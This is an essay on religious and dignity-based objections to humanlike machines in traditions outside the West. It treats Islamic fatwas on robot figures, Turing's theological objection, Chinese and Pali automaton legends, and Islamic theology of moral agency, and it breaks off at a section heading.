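# Dignity-based and religious objections to humanlike machines outside Western debates

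## What is being objected to, and the terms of the debate

Religious and dignity-based objections to humanlike machines are reasons for refusing, limiting or redesigning machines that resemble people. These objections concern what a human being is, or what people owe to God and to one another. Jurists, monks, theologians and philosophers have raised them in Islamic, South Asian, East Asian, African and Indigenous traditions, though others in these traditions see no harm in such machines. The machines range from the mechanical servants of old legends to robot priests and chatbots.

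Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) focuses mainly on whether humans will lose control of the technology and whether it treats people fairly. Someone used to that debate may see a jurist's objection to a robot's face as superstition, or as an indirect way of raising safety concerns. Some of these objections probably are safety or fairness concerns expressed in religious terms, but many are not. To tell them apart, it helps to ask first what the machine resembles, and then why the objector thinks that resemblance is wrong.

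### Body, speech and role

A machine can resemble a person in body, in speech or in the role it takes. A mechanical figure that bows resembles a person only in body. *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (Peters, 2025) mentions "death bots", which converse with the bereaved and can do so without a body. A machine takes a person's role when it does the work of a priest, a nurse or a guard, even if it doesn't look human. Some machines combine all three, such as Mindar, a Japanese robot priest discussed in *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture* (Campbell and Cheong, 2023).

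Separating these kinds of likeness matters because an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. Someone who believes that God forbids carved figures of living beings can object on that ground to a robot with a face, but not to a chatbot. Removing the robot's face would not satisfy a person who fears that sons will hand their fathers' care to machines.

### Five objections

The oldest objection is that making a humanlike figure imitates divine creation. The wrong is done once the figure exists, whether or not it works or fools anybody, so a sculptor can commit it as well as an engineer. The objection applies mainly to making bodies, and it has little force in traditions without a creator who could be offended.

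Another complaint is that a machine lacks what makes someone a person, such as a soul, awareness, or the capacity to answer for its acts. This factual claim is not an objection by itself, since people don't object to ordinary tools for lacking souls. It needs a further premise, usually either that the machine's speech misrepresents what it is, or that an act such as a blessing or a verdict only counts when the right kind of being performs it.

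Another objection is that giving a machine the status of a person lowers human beings. It is aimed at law and custom more than engineering, and it depends heavily on the claim that the machine is not a person. Peters asks what would follow if a future machine did develop a self, and whether forcing it to keep to human aims would then be enslavement. An objector who allows that a machine could develop a self has to explain why recognising it would take anything away from humans.

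The objection that machines displace human relations or duties is quite different, because it applies even when the machine works well. A better machine makes the problem worse. If a robot nurse is good enough that the family don't need to step in, they can stay away from the bedside.

The last complaint is that a machine usurps sacred authority by preaching, ruling on religious law or performing a rite. Cheong's essay in the same collection complicates this objection, arguing that religious leaders decide which practices to automate and that a machine trained under their instruction can strengthen their authority. For example, the robot monk Xian'er answers difficult questions by saying it will ask its master, which raises the standing of the temple's head priest. Cheong's argument seems right for a robot that a temple commissions, but a general-purpose chatbot has no master to consult,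 so the objection probably applies to it more strongly.

### What "dignity" means

Several of these complaints are expressed as claims about dignity, the worth or standing of human beings that others must respect. The word is common in AI policy. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* that the European Union's AI Act uses it six times without defining it.

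In one sense, dignity is a status that God gives and that nobody earns or can lose. Christians ground it in the creation of humans in God's image. Immanuel Kant also treated dignity as inviolable, but grounded it in human reason and the capacity to give moral laws to oneself. Rueda and colleagues contrast both views with a dignity that varies from person to person. Historically it belonged to aristocrats who acted as their rank required, but it can also belong to people who have proper manners or who act virtuously. The dignity of virtuous people, an earned moral standing, is the form that matters for traditions of self-cultivation. In a third sense, which their scheme does not treat separately, a person has standing through relationships, by being someone's daughter or neighbour and by receiving and giving recognition.

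Rueda and colleagues object that people use the word "dignity" to defend opposite conclusions. Writers on ethics have appealed to it both for and against care robots for the elderly. A sex robot may respect the dignity of a disabled person's sexual life and offend the dignity of women. The God-given and Kantian senses also raise a puzzle, because if nothing can violate a person's worth, no machine can threaten it. Rueda and colleagues offer a charitable reading, that to violate someone's dignity is to treat them as if they lacked that worth. They add that "dignity" often stands in for a plainer reason, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm, and that it can end a discussion the plainer reason would have advanced. They recommend using the most concrete argument available.

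The advice works well when "dignity" stands in for another concept, such as autonomy. It works less well for a believer who objects because dignity is God's gift, since talking about autonomy would change the subject. A fair part of the contradiction also disappears once each speaker says which kind of dignity they mean, for example when they disagree about a son who buys a robot to wash and lift his elderly father.

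If status is God-given, the robot is permissible, but the father must not be valued less because he is weak or because a machine outperforms him, and no parliament has the authority to grant the machine the same standing. Kant's version is less firm on this last point. Rueda and colleagues cite the philosopher J.-S. Gordon, who argues that an AI with the right properties could have dignity on Kantian grounds, and Kęstutis Mosakas, who adds that neither an entity's material nor its origin determines whether it has dignity.

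If standing is earned by practising virtues, it is wrong to honour a machine for virtues it never practised. This is also a reason to object to machines that take away people's occasions to practise them. When a machine washes a father in his son's place, the concern is that the son may become a worse son, even if the father is perfectly clean.

In the relational sense, the father's dignity depends on whether he still has people around him. A robot that ends their visits is therefore objectionable, but a hoist that lets his frail wife keep looking after him is clearly acceptable. This sense leaves open whether a machine could itself take part in such relationships.

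This only partly answers the charge that "dignity" is vague. Two people who both believe in God-given worth can still disagree about the robot, one approving because it spares the father the embarrassment of being touched by a stranger, the other objecting because it treats him as not worth a person's time. Rueda and colleagues also doubt that "dignity", which has roots in Western philosophy and Christianity, can serve as a universal category. That doubt is sensible, and it applies to every translation that renders an Arabic, Chinese or Zulu idea as "dignity".

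### Catastrophe and fairness

The catastrophe framing is the view that the main danger of AI is loss of human control, mass death or extinction. Its adherents often call this existential risk, or x-risk. Its best-known expression is the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. The standard remedy is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend, whether or not it has a face. Peters distinguishes outer alignment, which is specifying a reward that captures human preferences, from inner alignment, which is making sure the trained system pursues that reward even in new circumstances.

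In the fairness framing, the main danger is biased or unequal treatment of people and groups, which is already happening. A typical case is a program that marks down job applications from women. Beth Singler, writing in Campbell and Cheong's collection, describes a growing schism between "AI Risk" and "AI Ethics". The AI Ethics camp works on automated decisions, algorithmic bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and some of its members derided signatories of the 2023 statement for ignoring their research on actual harms. Singler compares the split to one within some faiths, between believers who work in the here and now and believers who look to a coming tribulation. Neither camp considers a machine's likeness to a person wrong in itself.

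### Turing's theological objection

The British mathematician Alan Turing dealt with the religious objection at the very start of Western computing, in about a page of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts questions to hidden players and tries to tell the machine from the human. The game tests only whether a machine can converse like a human. Turing then listed objections, starting with the theological one. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given such a soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think.

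Turing rejected every part of this argument but tried to answer it in theological terms. He would have found it more convincing if it had classed animals with humans, because he saw a wider gap between living and lifeless things than between humans and other animals. He also objected that the argument limits God's omnipotence. God could surely give an elephant a soul if He saw fit, presumably along with a better brain to serve it, and Turing thought the same reasoning applied to machines. He argued that building such machines would no more usurp God's power than having children does, since in both cases people are "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". He then set theological reasoning aside and remarked that such arguments had a poor record, citing the biblical verses once used against Copernicus.

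He also asked in passing how Christians regard "the Moslem view that women have no souls", to show how arbitrary such doctrines look from outside. Islam does not teach this, and the Qur'an promises paradise to believing men and women alike.

Turing's reply is fairly strong against the argument he stated, because it shows that a believer in an all-powerful God cannot easily declare a thinking machine impossible. Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, nevertheless defends the objection and calls Turing's refutation "purported".

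Turing's reply leaves most of these objections unanswered. It addresses an opponent who says that a machine cannot think, but the complaints about status, displaced duties and sacred authority do not depend on whether it can. The reply only partly answers the charge of imitating creation. Its comparison with parents helps only if God does put a soul in the machine, and a person who objects to making lifeless likenesses of living beings is worried about the case in which no soul arrives. The reply also assumes one God who distributes souls, so it does not answer a Buddhist who accepts neither the God nor the soul.

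Turing made a second joke about religion when he discussed what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, held by people who find the consequences of thinking machines too dreadful and hope for the best. He thought a wish for human superiority lay behind both this objection and the popularity of the theological argument. He wrote that such people needed consolation more than refutation, and might look for it in the transmigration of souls. He may often be right about their motives, but that does not bear on whether the objection is sound. The joke also rather depends on readers not believing in rebirth.

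### Two old stories

Stories about humanlike machines are much older than computing. One is in the *Liezi*, a Daoist book whose text largely dates from the third or fourth century CE. In the English translation, *The Book of Lieh-tzu*, King Mu of Zhou is travelling home from the west when a craftsman named Yan Shi brings a companion to court. The companion strides about, sings in tune when Yan Shi pushes its cheek and dances in time when he clasps its hand. The king takes it for a man. When it winks and beckons to the royal concubines, he is furious and wants to execute Yan Shi immediately. The terrified craftsman cuts it open to show that it is made of leather, wood, glue and lacquer, with a full set of artificial organs. The king tries removing organs and finds that it cannot speak without the heart, see without the liver or walk without the kidneys. Satisfied, he asks with a sigh whether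 human skill can "achieve as much as the Creator", and takes the companion home in a carriage.

The king's anger concerns his concubines, and it fades when he learns that the offender is a machine. Nobody in the story accuses Yan Shi of sacrilege. "Creator" may mislead here, too, since the translator explains elsewhere in the volume that heaven is quite impersonal for Daoists. In his fourth-century commentary, Zhang Zhan did object to people who had lately been arguing that human intelligence comes from a mechanism. He granted that perfected human skill would hardly fall short of Creation, but called it a serious mistake to conclude that a thing has no spirit controlling it. This is recognisably the complaint, made some sixteen centuries before Turing, that a machine lacks what makes a person. Milburn (2025) discusses a Tang dynasty rhapsody that retells the story, and another about a female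 puppet whose beauty makes men lustful and women jealous.

The other story is about the Buddha's relics. Its fullest version is in the *Lokapannatti*, a work on cosmology in Pali, the scriptural language of Theravada Buddhism. The work's origin is obscure, but Gornall (2025), in *Conceptualising the World in Pali Literature*, reports an estimate that it was composed in Burma in the eleventh or twelfth century from a lost Sanskrit or possibly Prakrit source. The historian Adrienne Mayor retells the legend in *Robots guarded Buddha's relics in a legend of ancient India*, published in The Conversation. In Roma-visaya, the Greco-Roman world, machines trade, farm, and catch and execute criminals, and robot assassins hunt down any maker who leaves with the secret. A young man of Pataliputta, in north-eastern India, longs to learn the craft and is reborn in Roma-visaya. He marries the master's daughter,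 steals the plans and sews them into his thigh. The assassins kill him, but his son carries the body to India, takes out the plans and builds mechanical warriors for King Ajatasatru, who sets them to guard the relics underground. Two centuries later, the emperor Asoka finds the chamber, fights the machines and eventually commands them.

Mayor thinks the legend could go back to contacts between India and the Greek kingdoms, but concedes that most scholars place it in medieval times. The motif, at least, is older than the *Lokapannatti*, because a device guarding the relics appears in a fifth-century commentary by the monk Buddhaghosa (Karp 2021, *The Relics of the Buddha and the Elixir of Immortality*).

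Whether the legend contains an objection depends on the reader. Lourdusamy (2024), in *Technology and Human Liberation*, reads it as a warning that those who deal with such machines die by them, and that people should not give up their control of the world to automated systems. The thief's fate fits that reading, but the ending fits it poorly, since a celebrated Buddhist king takes over the machines and keeps them. The machines also perform a sacred duty for two hundred years, and nobody in the tale as Mayor tells it calls this improper. It is safer to use such tales as Cohen does in *I, Yantra*, as evidence of how Hindu, Buddhist and Jain authors thought about what a human being is.

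### Why "non-Western" is a loose label

In the *Lokapannatti*, the robots are a Western technology that an Indian had to steal. Knowledge and stories of such machines crossed the borders that the word "non-Western" suggests. Truitt, in *Surveillance, Companionship, and Entertainment*, notes that scholars in ninth-century Baghdad translated Greek handbooks on automata into Arabic, and that engineers in the Islamic world improved on the designs at a time when Latin Europe could not build them. Unease about these machines does not follow regional lines either. Truitt contrasts King Mu's court, which admires the craftsman, with European tales about the philosophers Albertus Magnus and René Descartes, in which ignorant people destroy the automaton out of fear.

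The label also groups people by what they are not. It covers Muslim jurists, who believe one God made everything, and Buddhist monks, who believe in no creator. It also covers African and Asian Christians who read the same Bible as the theologians of Rome. Its one solid use is to show that an argument took place outside the European and North American discussion that has dominated talk about AI. Campbell and Cheong observed in 2023 that media coverage of AI mostly amplified white men with Western outlooks, and that the calmer voices tended to be hostile to religion. Narrower labels carry the same risk. In his paper, Turing attributed "the Moslem view" to hundreds of millions of people without naming one who held it.

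## Islamic law on making machines in human form

The Muslim jurists who object to humanlike machines sign their opinions, and they disagree about which machines the objection covers. They treat making a robot as a case of *taswir*, the Islamic legal term for making images or figures, especially solid figures of living beings. Many of their opinions are fatwas. A fatwa is a qualified jurist's answer to a question and does not bind all Muslims, so contradictory fatwas can coexist indefinitely.

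### "Make alive what you have created"

Avon (2020), in *Juristes musulmans contemporains, images et caricatures*, finds only one direct reference to images in the Qur'an. The passage is awkward for anyone who wants to forbid sculpture, because in it jinn (spirits) make statues for Solomon, whom Muslims regard as a prophet, and God tells the family of David to be thankful. Avon observes that jurists who forbid statues prefer to ignore the passage. A Saudi-sponsored French edition of the Qur'an addresses it in a short footnote stating that Solomon's law did not forbid making statues.

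The prohibition is based on hadiths, reports of what Muhammad said and did. Mufti Ismail Moosa quotes three of them in his answer to a robotics student on the website IslamQA. In one, God punishes the makers of images on the Day of Resurrection, and they are told, "Make alive what you have created." In another, a craftsman tells Ibn Abbas, the Prophet's cousin, that he earns his living by making pictures. Ibn Abbas warns him that God will punish a picture-maker until he blows life into the picture, which he will never be able to do. The man turns pale, and Ibn Abbas advises him to draw trees. In the third, God asks who does greater wrong than a person who tries to create as He creates, and challenges such people to make a grain of barley.

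Jurists infer from these reports that making such figures is forbidden because it imitates God's creation. Only God gives life, so a sculptor who makes the outward form of a living thing puts himself in God's place, even though he cannot bring it to life. A good purpose doesn't excuse this. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi, in a passage Moosa cites, held that making such a figure is a grave sin whether people will honour it or treat it as something lowly. Making a humanlike robot safe and unbiased would therefore not make it more acceptable.

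The argument doesn't explain why carving a man should be worse than carving an ear of barley, since God created both. Jurists use Ibn Abbas's advice about trees to confine the offence to depicting beings that have a soul. That is a fair reading of the reports, but it makes the offence narrower than the phrase "imitating God's creation" suggests.

A rival reason for the prohibition is the danger of idolatry. Avon recounts a report that Muhammad was angry at a curtain with figures on it, which his wife Aisha had made, but accepted cushions of the same kind because nobody could worship what they sat on. If the danger of worship is the real reason, the prohibition might lapse wherever people have stopped worshipping statues. Much of the disagreement about robots is about which of these two reasons is the basis for the prohibition.

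### From statues to robots

Ghaida Kharif, a legal scholar at Imam Muhammad ibn Saud University in Saudi Arabia, took up the question after seeing a robot in the shape of a complete woman talk and welcome guests at a public event. In *التصوير في مجسمات الروبوت* ("Image-making in robot figures"), she first settles the law on statues and then applies it to machines. She leaves out flat pictures because a robot is solid and casts a shadow.

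She reports that the four Sunni schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, all allow solid figures of things without souls but forbid solid figures of humans and animals. Part of her evidence for the permission is a report in which the angel Gabriel tells Muhammad to have a statue's head cut off, so that it becomes like a tree. A robot is a solid figure, so it is lawful if its shape is abstract and forbidden if it has the shape of a person or an animal. She found no contemporary jurist who disagreed that abstract robots are lawful. The argument does not depend on intelligence or autonomy, so it rules out a shop dummy as well as the robot hostess.

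The four schools agree a little less firmly than her summary suggests. As she notes, two major Hanafi authorities did not expressly call such figures forbidden. Al-Sarakhsi wrote of dislike, a milder category in Islamic law, and al-Kasani wrote of a prohibition without specifying its strength. She reconciles them with the other schools by citing a later Hanafi, Ibn Abidin, who explained that this dislike amounts to a ban.

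Kharif's main opponent is Ahmad al-Bur'i of al-Azhar University in Cairo, who allows robots in human form. He starts from the well-known exception for dolls. Muhammad did not object when Aisha played with dolls in his presence, and jurists explain this by the benefit of dolls, which train girls to bring up children. Al-Bur'i argues that an exception with a known reason extends to everything that shares the reason. He concludes that robots should qualify too, because they do far more good than dolls.

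Kharif replies that the jurists who gave this reason limited the exception to small girls, whereas adults also use robots. Children also treat dolls roughly, but people don't treat robots that way. Her best reply is that a robot can do its useful work without a human shape. Al-Bur'i's argument works only if the benefit comes from the human form, and a machine that mops floors doesn't need a face. The reply is weaker for machines that must resemble a person to be useful, such as the dummy patients nurses practise on.

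Other jurists apply the exception for toys broadly. *Al-Kafi #1331*, from the Office of the Mufti of the Federal Territory, answers a Malaysian who threw out the family's toys after a religious teacher called them forbidden. The mufti allows dinosaurs, toy robots and action figures, for play or for teaching, and cites a medieval jurist who called the exception for toys the majority view. He reasons that children don't worship or honour their toys, and often pull the heads off. This reasoning doesn't depend on training mothers, and it would arguably also cover a cleaning robot, which nobody honours.

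### Two tests for a robot's body

Jurists who agree that the rule on statues covers robots must still decide how much human likeness is forbidden. Scholars at Dar al-Mustafa, a seminary in Tarim, Yemen, answered a question about robots without human faces, and Weltch presents their ruling in English in *Is It Permissible to Produce Robots That Don't Resemble Human Beings?* They ruled that making such a robot is a major sin if it has all its limbs, even if it is used only for cleaning, because its shape is still human.

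A figure's lawfulness depends on whether its body is complete enough to live. Some Shafi'i jurists, including one whom Weltch calls only Ibn Hajar, permit a figure with no lower half because it could not survive. Imam Ramli and others forbade even that. A missing limb that a person can live without makes no difference. Missing internal organs make no difference either, because the test concerns outward resemblance, so King Mu would not have made Yan Shi's mechanical companion more lawful by pulling out its liver.

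Moosa uses a different test. He forbids machines in the shape of humans, animals or insects, but accepts one that has no face, or whose mouth, nose and eyes are not visible. He doesn't explain why he chose the face, but his references suggest where the idea comes from. Hanafi law books say that a statue with its head cut off is not a statue, and one of them, *al-Hidaya*, explains that this means a head that has been effaced. A blank face presumably counts as an effaced head. The same book adds that nobody worships a figure without a head. This is the idolatry reason again, but the hadiths that Moosa quotes against robots are mostly about imitation.

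Under his test, the student may study robotics and do research, and he may work for a robotics company to benefit mankind, provided that he has no part in sculpting a robot's facial features.

The Yemeni scholars allow people to keep a complete humanoid robot for cleaning, farming or other services, even though they consider making one a major sin. They do not allow people to keep one as an ornament, as an object of reverence or to satisfy a physical desire. Scholars also disagree about whether the angels of mercy will enter a house with such a servant in it. Ibn Hajar thought they stay away, but Ramli al-Kabir thought they still come, because the Prophet kept two pillows with figures on them. Weltch gives Ramli's view as the established one in the Shafi'i school.

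A household may therefore own a machine that no Muslim may build. This makes more sense if the wrong is the act of imitation, which the owner did not commit. But the owner has probably paid somebody else to commit it, and Weltch doesn't discuss that. However, a Kuwaiti encyclopaedia of law, which Moosa cites, forbids buying and selling such figures as well as making them.

### Three machines

The two tests can be applied to three products. The first is a walking robot with a head, arms and legs but a blank panel for a face. The second is a robot hotel receptionist with eyes, a nose and a mouth, whose body ends at the waist, where it is bolted to a desk. The third is a text-only chatbot.

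The Yemeni ruling forbids making the walking robot because its body is complete, but Moosa's test permits it because no features are visible. Moosa's test forbids the receptionist because it has a face, while the Yemeni ruling allows it if one follows Ibn Hajar, but not if one follows Ramli. A faceless torso on wheels would pass both tests, though Ramli's view would still forbid it. A shape that resembles no living thing would be permitted under all of these views.

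Kharif quotes a Hanbali work that exempts both a body without a head and a head without a body, because neither is the image of an animal. By that standard, a robot that is only a talking head is lawful, even with a face that Moosa would reject.

Neither test applies to a chatbot, which has no limbs or face, although it may converse more like a person than either of the robots. The hadiths concern people who make forms, and both fatwas apply them to forms, so a jurist would have to stretch the reasoning to cover chatbots, for example by arguing that fluent conversation imitates a soul more closely than a pair of legs does. The serious Islamic objections to chatbots come from other sources, chiefly doctrines about who can be morally accountable.

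A chatbot with a portrait would be a different case, because the portrait is itself an image. Khaled Al Houli, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Photography and its Rulings*, treats the generation and editing of pictures by AI as a separate question.

### Jurists who see no objection

Weltch briefly records another opinion, that making a figure is not strictly forbidden unless it is an idol that people worship instead of God. On this view all three products are lawful. The opinion has a long history. The Shafi'i jurist al-Istakhri, who died in 940, held that the prohibition belonged to the Prophet's lifetime, when people had only just given up their idols. Avon notes that the later hadith scholar Ibn Hajar al-Asqalani (not the Ibn Hajar of the Yemeni ruling) also reported that some limited the threat to that period.

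The permissive view has official support in Egypt. *Financing the Development of Artificial Intelligence Maid* (Sitiris, Busari and colleagues, 2023) reports that Magdi Ashur, an adviser to the country's Grand Mufti, allowed people to make and use humanoid robots, provided that the robots serve a beneficial purpose and nobody idolises or misuses them. Supporters of this view cite the statues in the Qur'anic story of Solomon.

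Kharif has two answers to the claim that only worship matters. First, she points out that the reason given in the hadiths is imitation, and a useful robot imitates as much as a useless one. This is a strong argument, since the words about creating as God creates are hard to read as a warning against idolatry alone. Second, she says that people have been tempted to venerate images since Noah's time and still are, so nobody can say the danger has passed. This is harder to accept for a machine that cleans floors, although the robots now working in temples give her some support.

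Some humanlike bodies remain objectionable even without the imitation argument. Sitiris and colleagues accept in principle that Islamic banks could finance robot maids, but they worry that a man who buys one built to look like a woman might be led into sexual wrongdoing. Like the imitation argument, this objection concerns the machine's body, but the remedy would be to make the design less alluring rather than less complete.

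Most pre-modern jurists probably prohibited solid human and animal figures, but they were never unanimous. Avon finds that Sunni jurists today range from those who accept only photographs to those who accept statues of men and women. Some religious authorities nevertheless treat the matter as settled. MV Republic's *Fatwa council rules animal monuments forbidden under Islamic law* reports that the Supreme Council for Fatwa in the Maldives has ruled against monuments that depict animals and has claimed a scholarly consensus against making and displaying idols.

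### Automata at Muslim courts

Muslim engineers were building humanlike machines while the jurists were writing. The most famous is al-Jazari, who served the Artuqid rulers at Diyarbakir, in what is now south-eastern Turkey. In 1206 he completed a book that explains how to build dozens of devices, including a boat with four mechanical musicians, an elephant-shaped clock with a moving driver, and a mechanical servant that pours water for guests to wash with.

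These machines show that a Muslim ruler could commission mechanical human figures and that an engineer could openly take credit for them. They are weaker evidence about the law, because al-Jazari designed some of his figures for drinking parties, and a court that ignored the prohibition on wine could also have ignored the one on statues.

The jurist al-Qarafi, who died in Egypt in 1285, built machines in human form himself. He had heard of a candlestick made for the sultan al-Kamil, from which a figure emerged every hour to stand in attendance, while another wished the sultan a happy morning at dawn. Al-Qarafi built his own version, adding a lion whose eyes changed colour, two birds that dropped pebbles, and a figure that rose at daybreak with a finger in its ear, as if giving the call to prayer. He admitted that he could not make the figure speak. He also built an animal that walked, turned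 from side to side and whistled.

Al-Qarafi, a leading Maliki jurist who upheld the prohibition on statues, described these machines in a book on legal theory. Either he was openly breaking his own rule or he did not consider an automaton a statue, and the second seems more likely. If he was right, Kharif's argument fails because it classes the robot as another solid figure, and her evidence about statues, however good, does not apply to robots.

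Al-Bur'i cites al-Qarafi to argue that the prohibition covers only figures that people might worship. Kharif answers that anyone's conduct may be rejected if it conflicts with an explicit statement of the Prophet. This rule about authority is orthodox enough, but it does not explain why al-Qarafi, a jurist who knew the same hadiths, saw no conflict.

### Resolution 258

The nearest thing to a collective position on AI is *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy adopted in Doha in May 2025. The academy is the Islamic law body of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, which brings together most Muslim-majority states. The resolution makes developing and using AI permissible by default, subject to six conditions.

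A system must be lawful in its purpose, use, funding and outcomes. It must bring benefit and prevent harm, and it must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols, or threaten individuals, society or national security. Developers and users must protect information, along with public and private rights and freedoms. Users must also be honest and transparent and keep proper documentation. The council, which had also reviewed the Riyadh Charter on AI, left open whether the law should grant AI legal personality and recommended a study of the question.

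None of the six conditions mentions a robot's shape, but scholars still consider the issue. *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 33 papers on AI presented at the Doha session and assessed them on five criteria, including the imitation of divine creation. It found that most of the scholars rejected AI as a legal subject, so the study of legal personality will not start from a neutral position.

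Jurists on either side can accept the council's resolution because it does not address bodies. In Islamic law a specific prohibition overrides a default permission, so Kharif could accept the whole resolution and still forbid a robot in the shape of a woman. Al-Bur'i could reply that human form is not among the conditions the council listed. Neither can fairly claim the academy's support. The resolution does cover text chatbots, which fall outside both fatwas, but the conditions that apply to them concern honesty, privacy and respect for religion and do not draw on the hadiths about image-makers.

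## Islamic theology on human status and moral accountability

Islamic law on image-making mostly doesn't apply to chatbots. Muslim theologians who object to them argue instead from the beliefs that God gave human beings an honoured place in creation and that God holds them accountable for what they do. Writers often treat these beliefs as one, but they cover different cases. A newborn, for example, has this honoured place but no religious duties under Islamic law.

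### Honour and stewardship

The main text on human honour is Qur'an 17:70, in which God declares that He has honoured the children of Adam and preferred them to much of what He created. *Artificial Intelligence on the Axis of Religion*, published in the journal of Diyanet, Turkey's religious affairs directorate, takes the verse to mean that people rank above most creatures because of their intelligence and will. It also objects to reducing people to matter without spirit or values, which it describes as making them robots. This objection is to a way of thinking about humans, and it would apply even if nobody built a humanlike machine.

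The Qur'an also calls the human being a *khalifa*, God's steward or deputy on earth. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), a study from the American University of Sharjah, links this office to responsibility, citing a verse in which God makes people successors on earth to test them through what He has given them. On this reading, someone who hands a decision to a machine must still answer for it. In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper for the Muslim research organisation Yaqeen Institute, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues apply the idea to engineers and executives. They treat technical decisions as acts of stewardship that require weighing, among other things, the electricity and water that data centres use.

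Similar reasoning can favour machines. Ayatollah Nouri Hamadani, a senior Shia jurist, starts from a verse saying that God made everything in the heavens and on earth serve people. He concludes that using new technology fits the human purpose on earth and warns that believers who are slow to adopt it will suffer for the delay (Takhshid, 2025, *ChatGPT and the Marjaʿ*).

Qur'an 17:70 says that God preferred humans to "much of" creation, not all of it, though people often read more into the verse. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, a leading Sunni theologian who died in 1210, argued that if humans outranked everything, God would have said so. In his last major work he placed the angels of heaven above humans, and he limited Adam's stewardship to the earth, which he thought a small place. Most theologians of his own school, the Ash'arites, disagreed and ranked prophets and righteous people above the angels.

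Al-Razi's reading makes the honour argument more modest but easier to defend. If God can honour people while creating something higher, then a superior machine would not take away anything God gave them. Such a machine would not automatically outrank people either. Al-Razi counted knowledge and power in the angels' favour, but he meant insight into God's decrees and tireless strength in worship, and a machine's ability to beat people at chess would not obviously count as either.

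### When people are no longer the cleverest

In *Answering Divine Love*, Çelik (2023) thinks the usual account of what sets humans apart will fail. He begins with the angels in the Qur'an, who ask why God would create such a harmful creature when He already has faultless worshippers. Pre-modern Sunni commentators answered by pointing to human knowledge and stewardship. Çelik calls both markers "brittle" because he expects them to disappear once there is an artificial superintelligence, a machine that exceeds people in intelligence and power.

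He is probably right about knowledge. *Kalām, Humans and AI* already lists among machines' achievements the proof of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or longer. His argument about stewardship is less convincing. If being God's steward means having the most power on earth, a stronger machine could displace people. But if stewardship is a post that God assigned, with a test attached, a machine would not acquire it just by being better qualified.

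Çelik's alternative comes from Ibn al-Arabi, the Andalusian mystic who died in 1240. He often cited a saying in which God describes Himself as a hidden treasure who loved to be known, and so created the world. Hadith critics dispute its authenticity. Çelik proposes that people are distinctive in how fully they can respond to this love. They do so by imitating divine virtues that defy ordinary logic, and by showing fragility and lack where one might expect excellence. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, gives mercy and forgiveness as examples of these divine virtues. Forgiving someone who deserves punishment is hard to justify by calculation, and a being that lacked nothing might struggle to see the point of it.

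This does not permanently exclude machines. Çelik allows that a superintelligence would already respond to God's love in part, but says it would have to make strides to respond as well as humans do. An engineer could easily build a machine that breaks, but that is hardly the fragility of someone who needs God and knows it. His answer gives Muslims a much stronger reason to stop valuing people for their cleverness than to refuse the machine.

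### The five marks of a moral agent

The argument from accountability concerns the *mukallaf*, a being who is morally responsible and bound by religious duty. In *What distinguishes humans from AI robots*, a September 2026 essay in Canopy Forum, Mariam al-Attar, who works on Islamic theology and moral philosophy, uses this argument to deny that robots are moral agents.

She does not argue that robots lack souls, and she points out that most early Muslim theologians did not believe in a soul separate from the body. From the eighth century onwards they argued about free will, and therefore about which part of a person has the power to act. Most, including the rival Mu'tazilite and Ash'arite schools, said it was the body. Al-Ash'ari, after whom the Ash'arites are named, defined man as this visible body with its particular structure. Mainstream theologians adopted the idea of a distinct soul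 only in the late eleventh century, probably under the influence of the philosopher Ibn Sina (Avicenna).

Abd al-Jabbar, a Mu'tazilite who died in 1025, argued that the whole composite body, not something inside it, lives and acts. He held that the power to act cannot exist without a body, just as blackness cannot exist without a black object. He took spirit to be breath, which a body needs to live, as it needs blood. He cared less about what humans are made of than about what makes someone responsible, and he described a moral agent as able, knowing, perceiving, living and willing. Al-Attar concludes that moral agency belongs to humans and not to robots, however advanced they become.

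A robot with cameras and legs that could recognise which acts are unjust and choose between several courses of action would seem, from its behaviour, to perceive and to know. *Kalām, Humans and AI* quotes Abd al-Jabbar's explanation of the other marks, in which the agent must be able to produce an act and to direct it one way rather than another. A robot can arguably do that too. But he then says that nobody can be capable without being alive, so the robot does not count as "able" because it is not "living".

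Much therefore depends on what "living" means. In Abd al-Jabbar's system, it seems to mean whatever condition allows a being to know and act, and blood and breath are what that condition requires in a human body. He cannot have meant only having blood and breath, because the Mu'tazilites called God living although God has no body. That narrower definition would exclude machines automatically, and the other four marks would hardly matter. The Qur'an also describes the jinn as made of fire and subject to judgment, so Muslims already accept that some accountable beings are not human. Abd al-Jabbar had no reason to ask whether a structure other than the human body could support the condition he called "living".

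He could still reply, in line with the hadiths on image-making, that only God gives life. An engineer then could not make a moral agent, but God could still make one out of the engineer's machine. So the five marks exclude today's robots fairly clearly, but they do not support al-Attar's "no matter how". Her better argument for refusing robots rights is that persons, unlike machines, are vulnerable and have needs they must meet to survive.

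The Ash'arites have a simpler argument against holding machines morally accountable. They hold that duties come from revelation, and no prophet has brought a law to machines. They cannot exclude machines for lacking real causal power, because in their view people lack it too. God creates every human act, and people only "acquire" the acts God creates through them. The argument from revelation is harder for the Mu'tazilites, the school that trusted reason most. Abd al-Jabbar thought that any sound intellect recognises manifest injustice as wrong without needing scripture, so a machine that truly recognised it would seem to be under obligation already.

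### Intention, souls and matter that praises God

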